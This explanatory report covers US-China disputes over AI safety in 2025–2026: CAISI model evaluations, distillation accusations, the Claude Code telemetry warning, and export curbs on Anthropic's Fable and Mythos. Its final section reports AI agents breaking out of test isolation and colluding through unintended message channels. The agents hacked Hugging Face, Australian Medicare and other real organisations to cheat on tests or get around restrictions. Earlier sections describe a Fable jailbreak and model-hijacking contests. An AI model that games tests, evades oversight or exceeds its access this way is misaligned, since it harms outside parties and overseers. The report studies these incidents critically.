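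Private benchmarks are defensible because they avoid the risk that a developer has trained its model on the test questions, deliberately or not. The problem showed up in April 2026, when CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which included tests that had never been public. CAISI said it chose its tests before seeing the results. DeepSeek itself admitted a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, so the two estimates were not far apart.

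American models can also be hijacked, though DeepSeek's were much more vulnerable in 2025. In a public contest that CAISI analysed with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several AI companies, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each.

### What the later evaluations found

| Model, developer and report date | Capability | Safety and security |
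|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI, December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, behind the leading American ones | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind; cheaper than a comparable American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks | No results reported |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai, July 2026 | Overall level with GPT-5.2, which was seven months old | No public hijacking attack worked; refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the exploit-writing tasks |
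| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI, July 2026 (with UK AISI) | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber-attacks |

Two of these results contradict what Lutnick had said. V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American model, which reverses the 2025 finding on cost. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models in the comparison. CAISI published both results, which is some evidence that its testers were not simply writing what the Commerce Department wanted.

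The test set-up still affects the comparisons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the American models with the extra filters their developers use, and the Chinese models without them, as a customer hosting those models would run them. This fairly reflects what each customer gets, but it is a less fair measure of how much effort Z.ai puts into safety. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own online service might have performed differently. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

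The Kimi K3 result is the most worrying of the set. In one of ten attempts, the model completed the whole simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that the network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so a real company would be harder to attack. But Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters within days, after which nobody could withdraw it or enforce limits on it.

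CAISI's freedom to publish came into doubt in June 2026. On 2 June Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to officials asking them to let the work continue, partly because public reports on DeepSeek help businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The two July reports in the table came out after his letter, and both were about Chinese models. If CAISI now publishes only on foreign models, the public will learn about American ones mainly when they are used as comparisons.

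### Accusations from American companies

Apart from the government's test results, much of the case came from companies that compete with Chinese developers. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state had used its model Claude for espionage against about thirty organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, although it sometimes exaggerated or invented its results.

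Outsiders could not check much of this. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that security firms usually release so that others can look for the same attackers, and it gave few grounds for blaming Beijing. Chinese officials denied involvement. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic stood to gain from the accusation because it was campaigning for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but it is unlikely to have invented the attack outright, since admitting that spies had got past its safeguards could hurt it. The House Homeland Security Committee soon asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Even if the attribution is correct, the attackers used an American closed model, so the episode is evidence about Chinese spying and Claude's safeguards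 rather than the safety of Chinese models.

Accusations of distillation followed in February 2026. OpenAI accused DeepSeek, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, for 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba as well. The evidence is in the American companies' own logs. DeepSeek had told the reviewers of a 2025 paper in *Nature* that it did not deliberately train R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it used included text written by OpenAI's models.

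### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

Distilling a model against its provider's terms is a commercial wrong, but treating it as a safety problem requires a further argument. Anthropic argued in February that copied models are unlikely to keep the originals' protections, so dangerous abilities would spread without safeguards. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* describes a memo of 23 April in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, went further, writing that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols.

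The weaker version of the claim makes technical sense. A lab that distils a model collects its useful answers and has little reason to collect its refusals, so the copy does not learn when to refuse. Many American safeguards are also separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a competitor cannot copy those from the model's output. But the lab can still train the copy to refuse afterwards, as it would any other model, so whether the copy ends up with safeguards depends on that later training.

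A proper test would train the same model twice, with and without the copied data, and compare the refusals. Neither the White House nor the companies have published one. CAISI's evaluations are a rough substitute, and their results are mixed. DeepSeek's 94% compliance rate and Kimi K3's willingness to attempt attacks fit the argument. GLM-5.2 does not fit it well. American agencies later accused its developer, Z.ai, of distilling billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, yet GLM-5.2 was the most robust of the Chinese models CAISI compared. This comparison is loose because it is unclear how much of that data was used to train GLM-5.2.

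Publishing a model's parameters probably matters more for safety than copying does. CAISI notes that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals, and this applies to OpenAI's gpt-oss as much as to GLM-5.2. Several Chinese models whose makers are accused of copying have weak safeguards, but the published evidence does not show that copying weakened them, and none of it suggests that anyone removed safeguards on purpose.

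### From the April memo to the September advisory

Congress and the White House acted within a day of each other. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), would require assessments of model copying and a public list of those responsible, and would provide powers to sanction them. In his memo, Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American AI companies and to look for ways to hold the copiers to account. The memo came three weeks before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. The Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

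In July senior American officials signalled that they were considering investigations and sanctions. China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July by accusing the United States of "AI hegemony". China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026) also reports the ministry's argument that Chinese models came out at about the same time as leading American ones. That does not rule out copying, because a lab can distil a rival's previous model while the rival prepares the next. The ministry made a better point when it cited nearly 200 American startups that had asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open models.

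On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models since late 2024. The agencies listed the models each company had targeted and described how the companies spread requests over many accounts and resellers to avoid detection. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), MiniMax switched its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". They offered no direct evidence for this, and awareness would not mean that the government directed the campaigns.

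The agencies' account of DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. SecureWorld summarises it as a campaign that fed the training of V3 and R1 and targeted models including Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those four existed, so their answers can only have gone into later versions. The agencies also called DeepSeek's training cost figure of 5.6 million dollars misleading because it left out the copied data. That figure is for the first V3, so the criticism has to rest on older models, such as the GPT-4 variants also on the list. The agencies may well be right about the later campaigns, which they describe in more detail.

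The Chinese replies came within a day. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said she had not read the reports and asked Washington to stop making unfounded accusations. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and said that American firms had distilled Chinese models too (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The two cases differ because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that permits distillation, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. The charge of double standards is stronger on training data, since American AI companies face lawsuits from authors and artists who say the companies trained on their work without permission (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*). In the same statement, the commerce ministry threatened "resolute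 countermeasures" against any sanctions and offered to discuss AI in the dialogue the two leaders had agreed on.

The agencies also advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers without telling them, and to inform legitimate researchers of any changes. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that with every false alarm, an ordinary customer gets worse answers and cannot know it. If a company mistook an outside safety tester for a copier, the tester would publish wrong results.

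By mid-October Washington had put none of the six on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile restricted users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which makes its model's reasoning harder to extract. In November the Commerce Department introduced a rule limiting Chinese developers' access to data centres abroad. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the two measures together delayed models including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chip controls date from 2022, well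 before any of the safety findings, but distillation gave officials another argument for them because copying can make up for missing chips.

### The House inquiry into American users

In April 2026 the House committees on homeland security and on competition with China began investigating American companies that use Chinese models. They wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and on 31 July to the delivery company DoorDash. The first two letters became news in July, the same week that China's industry ministry warned users about Anthropic's Claude Code.

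The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) opens its joint report, published on 20 November, with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through small American networks and later cost billions of dollars to remove. Answers from Airbnb and DoorDash show how ordinary the use of Chinese models has become. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen that help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, and that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, but DoorDash thought that replacing one of its models, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

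The Huawei comparison works only in part. Network equipment needs updates and spare parts from its maker, which gives the maker lasting leverage over the customer. A downloaded model would keep working even if Alibaba disappeared, and the committees accept that running it on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. Much of their concern is also commercial. One of their five findings is that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price customers want, and their first group of recommendations is about building one. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven, which is at least half right.

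The committees' safety finding is that Chinese models may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A developer could train a model to misbehave only in rare circumstances, and a short test might miss it. But by that reasoning, no test result could clear a Chinese model. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have evidence they cannot show. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no accusation of lawbreaking against the three American companies in the parts of the report it reviewed.

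### What Chinese developers publish about safety

Chinese developers test their models more than their public reports show. A national standard for public AI services lists 31 risks, beginning with political ones, and says models should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. The companies give their results to regulators but rarely to anyone else, and they publish little about dangerous abilities. CAISI noted that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without any results on cyber abilities, hijacking or safeguards. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu (as Z.ai was then called) failing grades for safety, partly because they disclosed so little.

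Research institutes have published more. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory issued a report in July 2025 on how recent models performed in seven areas, including cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most of them belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version of R1 with stronger safeguards. Ticong repeats Huawei's claim, based on the company's own tests, that this version blocks nearly all common threats.

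DeepSeek disclosed the weakness on which Washington's case relied most before CAISI published its 94% figure. On 17 September 2025, thirteen days before CAISI's publication, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, with a long supplement on safety. DeepSeek rated the model without filters as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and said that the filters on its own service made it much safer. It also reported that jailbreaks worked far better on open models that people run without such filters, and advised anyone deploying R1 to add their own.

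## Restricted access: the Claude Code warning and the curbs on Mythos and Fable

Unlike DeepSeek, Anthropic does not publish its models' parameters. Customers use the models over the internet, so the company can decide who has access. Anthropic counts this control among its safeguards, but the people it shuts out can present it as unfair. In the summer of 2026, Beijing complained about how Anthropic monitored its users, and the US government briefly cut off all foreigners from the company's two newest models.

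### The ban on Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic's terms of service already excluded customers in China, but Chinese groups could still use Claude through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, published on 4 September 2025, excluded any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in an excluded country, wherever the company operates. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group therefore lost access regardless of how it had been using the model.

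Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that subsidiaries could build products that serve the Chinese military. It also feared that the subsidiaries would distil its models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. In the same announcement, it renewed its call for strong export controls. Military misuse is a safety concern, but holding back competitors is a commercial and strategic aim. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) described the aim as stopping an American adversary from advancing in AI.

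Anthropic gave no example of a subsidiary that had passed anything to the military. The espionage campaign it reported that November made the worry more plausible, but spies can use false accounts to hide who owns their employer. The ownership rule therefore mainly affects companies that register honestly, and many of those would have been ordinary businesses.

The rule caused lasting resentment. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, a 2026 account of Chinese commentary, reports that many people in China saw the distillation accusations of February 2026 as hypocrisy, partly because of the earlier ban. It describes Anthropic as having become "too woke to be trusted" in Washington and the most hawkish AI company in Beijing's eyes.

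### The warning about Claude Code

Claude Code is a program that runs on developers' own computers and uses a Claude model to read and edit their code. Anthropic does not officially sell it in China, but many developers there use it.

On 8 July 2026 the National Vulnerability Database, a platform run by China's industry ministry, warned that Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 contained a serious security "backdoor". According to the database, a built-in monitoring mechanism could send a user's location and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without consent (Reuters). Anthropic denied that Claude Code contained spyware or an intentional back door for espionage. *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute* (McCann, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the disputed function an anti-abuse experiment.

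Anthropic disputed the function's purpose but did not deny that it existed. The function was probably meant to find people using Claude from places where Anthropic forbids it. In 2025 the company had complained that firms from excluded countries kept gaining access "in various ways", and in February 2026 it had blamed Chinese developers for thousands of fraudulent accounts. It would need location and identity data to catch both. This is an inference from the company's motives and the kind of data involved, and Anthropic's phrase "anti-abuse" would also cover other misuse.

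The ministry's complaint about consent is its strongest. Developers expect Claude Code to send their instructions and parts of their code to Anthropic, because the model runs on remote servers, but they may not expect it to report where they are and who they might be. A company may reasonably enforce its terms, but it could tell users that it checks their location, as streaming services and banks commonly do.

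The word "backdoor" implies much more. In the Huawei dispute it meant a deliberate way in, but the mechanism that the Chinese database described sends information out, and nothing in the reported warning suggests that it lets Anthropic or the American government take control of a computer. The ministry's remedy also suggests a smaller problem. Constantin (2026), in *China and the US now warn against each other's AI*, wrote that China had told companies to drop the tool, but the database let users either uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to a newer one. The ministry probably would not have recommended an upgrade if it believed Anthropic was using the program to spy for Washington.

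Claude Code runs on the user's machine, so security researchers can test part of this by recording what version 2.1.196 sends and comparing it with a later version. That would show which data left the computer, but the public has to rely on Anthropic's account of what it did with the data afterwards.

Alibaba had already ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's tools from 10 July, so it was not simply obeying the ministry's notice. Constantin connects the order with reports that Anthropic was tracking Chinese users. Alibaba had a security reason to act on these, since it would not want a hostile competitor to learn which of its engineers were using Claude and for what. It also had an obvious reason to retaliate, because Anthropic had accused it of copying its models a few weeks earlier. Its engineers could use Alibaba's own Qwen models instead.

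### The limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of partners access so they could find weaknesses in software before attackers did.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers to guard its most dangerous abilities. The classifiers are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that an attacker who got slightly past the limit would still be far from anything dangerous.

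China had no access to Mythos. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported in August that Beijing, which promotes open AI abroad, privately feared this closed American model. The fear is reasonable because the companies in Glasswing could use Mythos to repair their own systems, while Chinese banks and power companies could not, and Chinese officials had no way to check how dangerous it was.

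### Eighteen days of export controls

Three days after the release, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by the Nigerian newspaper News Times. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, reports that even the National Security Agency, which had been testing Mythos, lost access.

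Officials gave Anthropic different reasons in conversation and in writing. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials were worried about a jailbreak of the model. Lutnick's letter instead warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Freifeld (2026), who saw a copy for Reuters.

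Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, found the jailbreak. They prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, attackers could easily have got the same help elsewhere.

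Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and wanted its product back on sale, so the comparisons need outside support, and they have some. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people from Nvidia and Adobe, backed the company's position in an open letter on 14 June. Anthropic also says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, though that is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

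David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave a different account of how the dispute began. He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model" and that Amodei had refused. Freifeld's source close to the company said the government had helped test Fable and approved its release. Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds after seeing Amazon's findings.

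The jailbreak does not explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5. Glasswing partners already had Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards, so they had little need to break Fable's safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* relays a report that officials suspected someone in China had gained access to Mythos. That suspicion would explain the espionage language in the letter, but the government published no evidence of such access, and Anthropic complained that Lutnick had given it no details.

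The legal tool was an odd choice for either purpose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick took a rule about military intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and applied it to nearly everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident. It is also doubtful that answering a question counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives the parameters. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that distillation lets foreigners extract a model's abilities through its answers, and cite Anthropic's own accusations against Chinese developers as proof.

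Lutnick's letter was secret. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Officials explained the emergency measure to the public only after Anthropic had announced it, so in the terms of securitization theory, the measure came before any attempt to persuade an audience.

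On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the controls, allowing Mythos 5 to go to approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he judged the safeguards against diversion adequate. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

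Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and advance copies of its reports on hostile users. It said these offers extended its past cooperation. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had moved closer to the American security agencies, which makes it harder to present the company's limits on access as purely its own decision.

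### Helberg's defence and the critics at home

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, defended the curbs two weeks after they ended. He told the *South China Morning Post* that the administration wanted to prevent cyberattacks on power grids, banks and other vital systems in the United States and allied countries. He also said the administration had gone through a process to release the technology safely (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*).

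Helberg's concern was legitimate, because a model that can find and exploit flaws better than most human experts could help someone attack a power grid. But the sensible process he described fits the end of the episode better than its beginning, when the government, which had tested Fable before its release, took it away without a formal review from the allies whose infrastructure he wanted to protect. Helberg also runs Pax Silica, an American initiative to keep China out of AI supply chains, so denying technology to China is part of his job.

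Some critics in the United States blamed Anthropic's own publicity for the curbs. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The *Financial Times* found that about five in every 1,000 words in public statements by Anthropic and Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive (Ars Technica, *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban*, 2026).

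The count measures how often Anthropic talks about danger, but it doesn't show that Lutnick acted because of that talk. Amazon's report and the administration's existing quarrel with the company over military uses of Claude are at least as likely to have influenced him. But Anthropic had said publicly that the model underneath Fable was exceptionally dangerous, which made a jailbreak sound worse than it was. The company wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, but it objected that this should happen through a law with clear standards.

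### Reactions in Beijing and among allies

In early June, before Lutnick's order, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, published a commentary saying that the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain". According to *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026), the commentary criticised American limits on investment, chip exports and cloud computing. It also called AI a new frontier for cooperation between China and the United States, whose leaders had agreed in May to start a government dialogue on it.

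*Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), an opinion article in the state-run *China Daily*, applied this argument to the curbs on Fable and Mythos. It said the order echoed Cold War tactics and called such controls "naive and futile". A day earlier, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) had accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and "deliberately erecting barriers to cooperation".

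Anthropic already excluded China, so Lutnick's order took away little that the company's terms had allowed Chinese customers. The paying customers who lost service were mostly Americans and citizens of friendly countries. This suited Beijing, because it could complain on behalf of the rest of the world.

Lawyers and industry specialists in allied countries also made the objection. *Banned From the Future* (2026), on the European legal site Verfassungsblog, argued that citizenship now decided who could use a vital technology. In Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), an Australian expert predicted that the decision would "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific. Britain had a particular reason to be annoyed, because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the order barred the institute's British staff from using the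 model.

After 12 June, the restrictions also gave customers outside the United States a practical reason to prefer a model that nobody could switch off. Nicholas Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, expected them to push users towards open models, including those of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Lo (2026) made the same point in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, published in the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba bought in 2016.

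### Preventing misuse or denying technology

A Chinese engineer who loses access to a model is equally worse off whether the person who ordered the restriction feared hackers or competitors. Both motives can be present, because a tool that finds flaws in software is useful to an attacker, to a defender and to a company trying to build a better tool. Asking officials what they intended is therefore not much help, and the design of a restriction is better evidence of its motive.

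A restriction meant to prevent misuse should target the users and models that pose the danger. The original Mythos release did this fairly well, since Anthropic kept the model from most Americans as well as from the Chinese. Lutnick's order did not, because an American criminal could have kept using Fable, jailbreak included, while a British hospital could not. He also didn't place the same controls on other models that, according to Anthropic, could do what Amazon had made Fable do. The 2025 ownership rule is also poorly targeted because it covers all of Anthropic's models, including those no better than ones a Chinese company can download.

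Whether the people shut out can get the same ability elsewhere also matters. Anthropic's proposed method of scoring jailbreaks starts with how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools. By that measure, keeping Fable's answers to Amazon's prompts from foreigners prevented almost no misuse. Mythos is different, because the best American models got much further than Kimi K3 in the simulated network attack that CAISI and UK AISI used in July. Withholding the strongest models therefore probably does deny attackers some ability, but it also denies that ability to Chinese defenders.

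Anthropic could address Beijing's suspicion of the restriction without opening access. Flaws that Mythos finds in widely used software affect Chinese users too. The restriction would look much more like protection if Anthropic and its partners promptly reported these flaws to every software maker, including Chinese ones, and the fixes reached users everywhere. If the fixes reach only American and allied systems, the suspicion is justified. Figures on which makers received reports, and how quickly, would be better evidence than a statement of intent.

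How a restriction ends can also indicate why it was imposed. Lutnick withdrew his restriction after Anthropic changed the classifier and the department reviewed the risk of diversion. This supports the official explanation, although the department had published no standard in advance and Anthropic had to find out what would satisfy it. The removal of China's ban on Japanese seafood was not linked to a fix in this way. Under Anthropic's ownership rule, a Chinese-owned company can regain access only by changing its owners, not by passing a test, opening its books or accepting monitoring.

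The ownership rule therefore serves both purposes, as Anthropic acknowledged when explaining it. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company was again urging tighter export controls so that the United States could extend its lead over China. Anthropic may sincerely believe that an American lead is itself a safety measure, but a Chinese regulator has no reason to accept that belief. When the company says that it collects users' locations only to prevent abuse, the regulator will hear that claim from a firm that openly wants China to fall behind.

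## The 2026 testing accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Thirteen days after China's industry ministry warned developers about Claude Code, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found similar accidents. A foreign government could use these cases against the United States with little left to prove, because the companies had published most of the evidence themselves.

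### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an AI agent had got into its systems, but did not say whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. A source told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that OpenAI had briefed the Trump administration first.

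OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. Each task requires the model to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to find out the most the models could do. It believed it had isolated the test machines from the internet, but the agents got out. They left one another messages in a system OpenAI had not intended for that purpose, and searched other companies' computers for the test's solutions. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents had opened five customer datasets.

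OpenAI let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the incident. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to work at OpenAI's offices for six days in total (beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)). METR took no payment. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

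The agents were trying to pass the test. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheated answers. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that this effort was pointless because its version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their answers. Some agents had read a public description of the test, which warned that the model must use the intended method as well as give a correct answer. Many agents therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answers they needed, without improving their scores.

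Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and neither investigation contradicts him. But OpenAI was careless by its own account. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, security staff opened an incident, rebuilt the affected system and let the tests resume without understanding what the agents had been doing. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

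METR's findings are more independent than OpenAI's, but they have limits. The most important is probably that OpenAI restricted the investigation to 7 to 13 July, because other OpenAI agents had already got into a foreign government's system in June. OpenAI could also redact the report, although the investigators say they noted any redactions that were important to their conclusions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed, so the record of what the agents did is not fully reliable.

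### The Australian breach

On 18 June OpenAI agents entered the statistics website of Medicare, Australia's health insurance scheme, and obtained aggregate spending data and some files that were not public. *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) lists this incident and three attempts that apparently failed, against a second Australian health agency, a university library in New Mexico and an American public data site. All the agents were collecting data for ordinary research tasks, not taking a hacking test, when they met a restriction and looked for a way round it.

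The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September and called it "obviously unacceptable". He said OpenAI had taken almost three months to tell his government. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, joined a forensic investigation. On 29 September OpenAI apologised and conceded it should have notified the government sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

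Some accounts made the breach sound worse than it was. *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* (Hall, 2026) introduces it as secret access to government "health care records", but Australian officials said the agents had not reached any individual's medical records. The delay in disclosing the breach is harder to excuse. A treaty has governed the reporting of reactor accidents since Chernobyl, but OpenAI had argued earlier in September that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

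OpenAI made that argument while defending its handling of another case, in which its agents had taken over an outside wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in tests. Fortune (2026) reported an allegation that OpenAI executives had pressed employees to keep quiet about the incident. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and did not say when it had learned of the incident. In October the company disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", but had not found or disclosed them for months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

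### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations, with the first break-in in April. In each case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another released malicious software that ran on 15 outside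 computers, then used what the software collected to enter a security company's systems. The third broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

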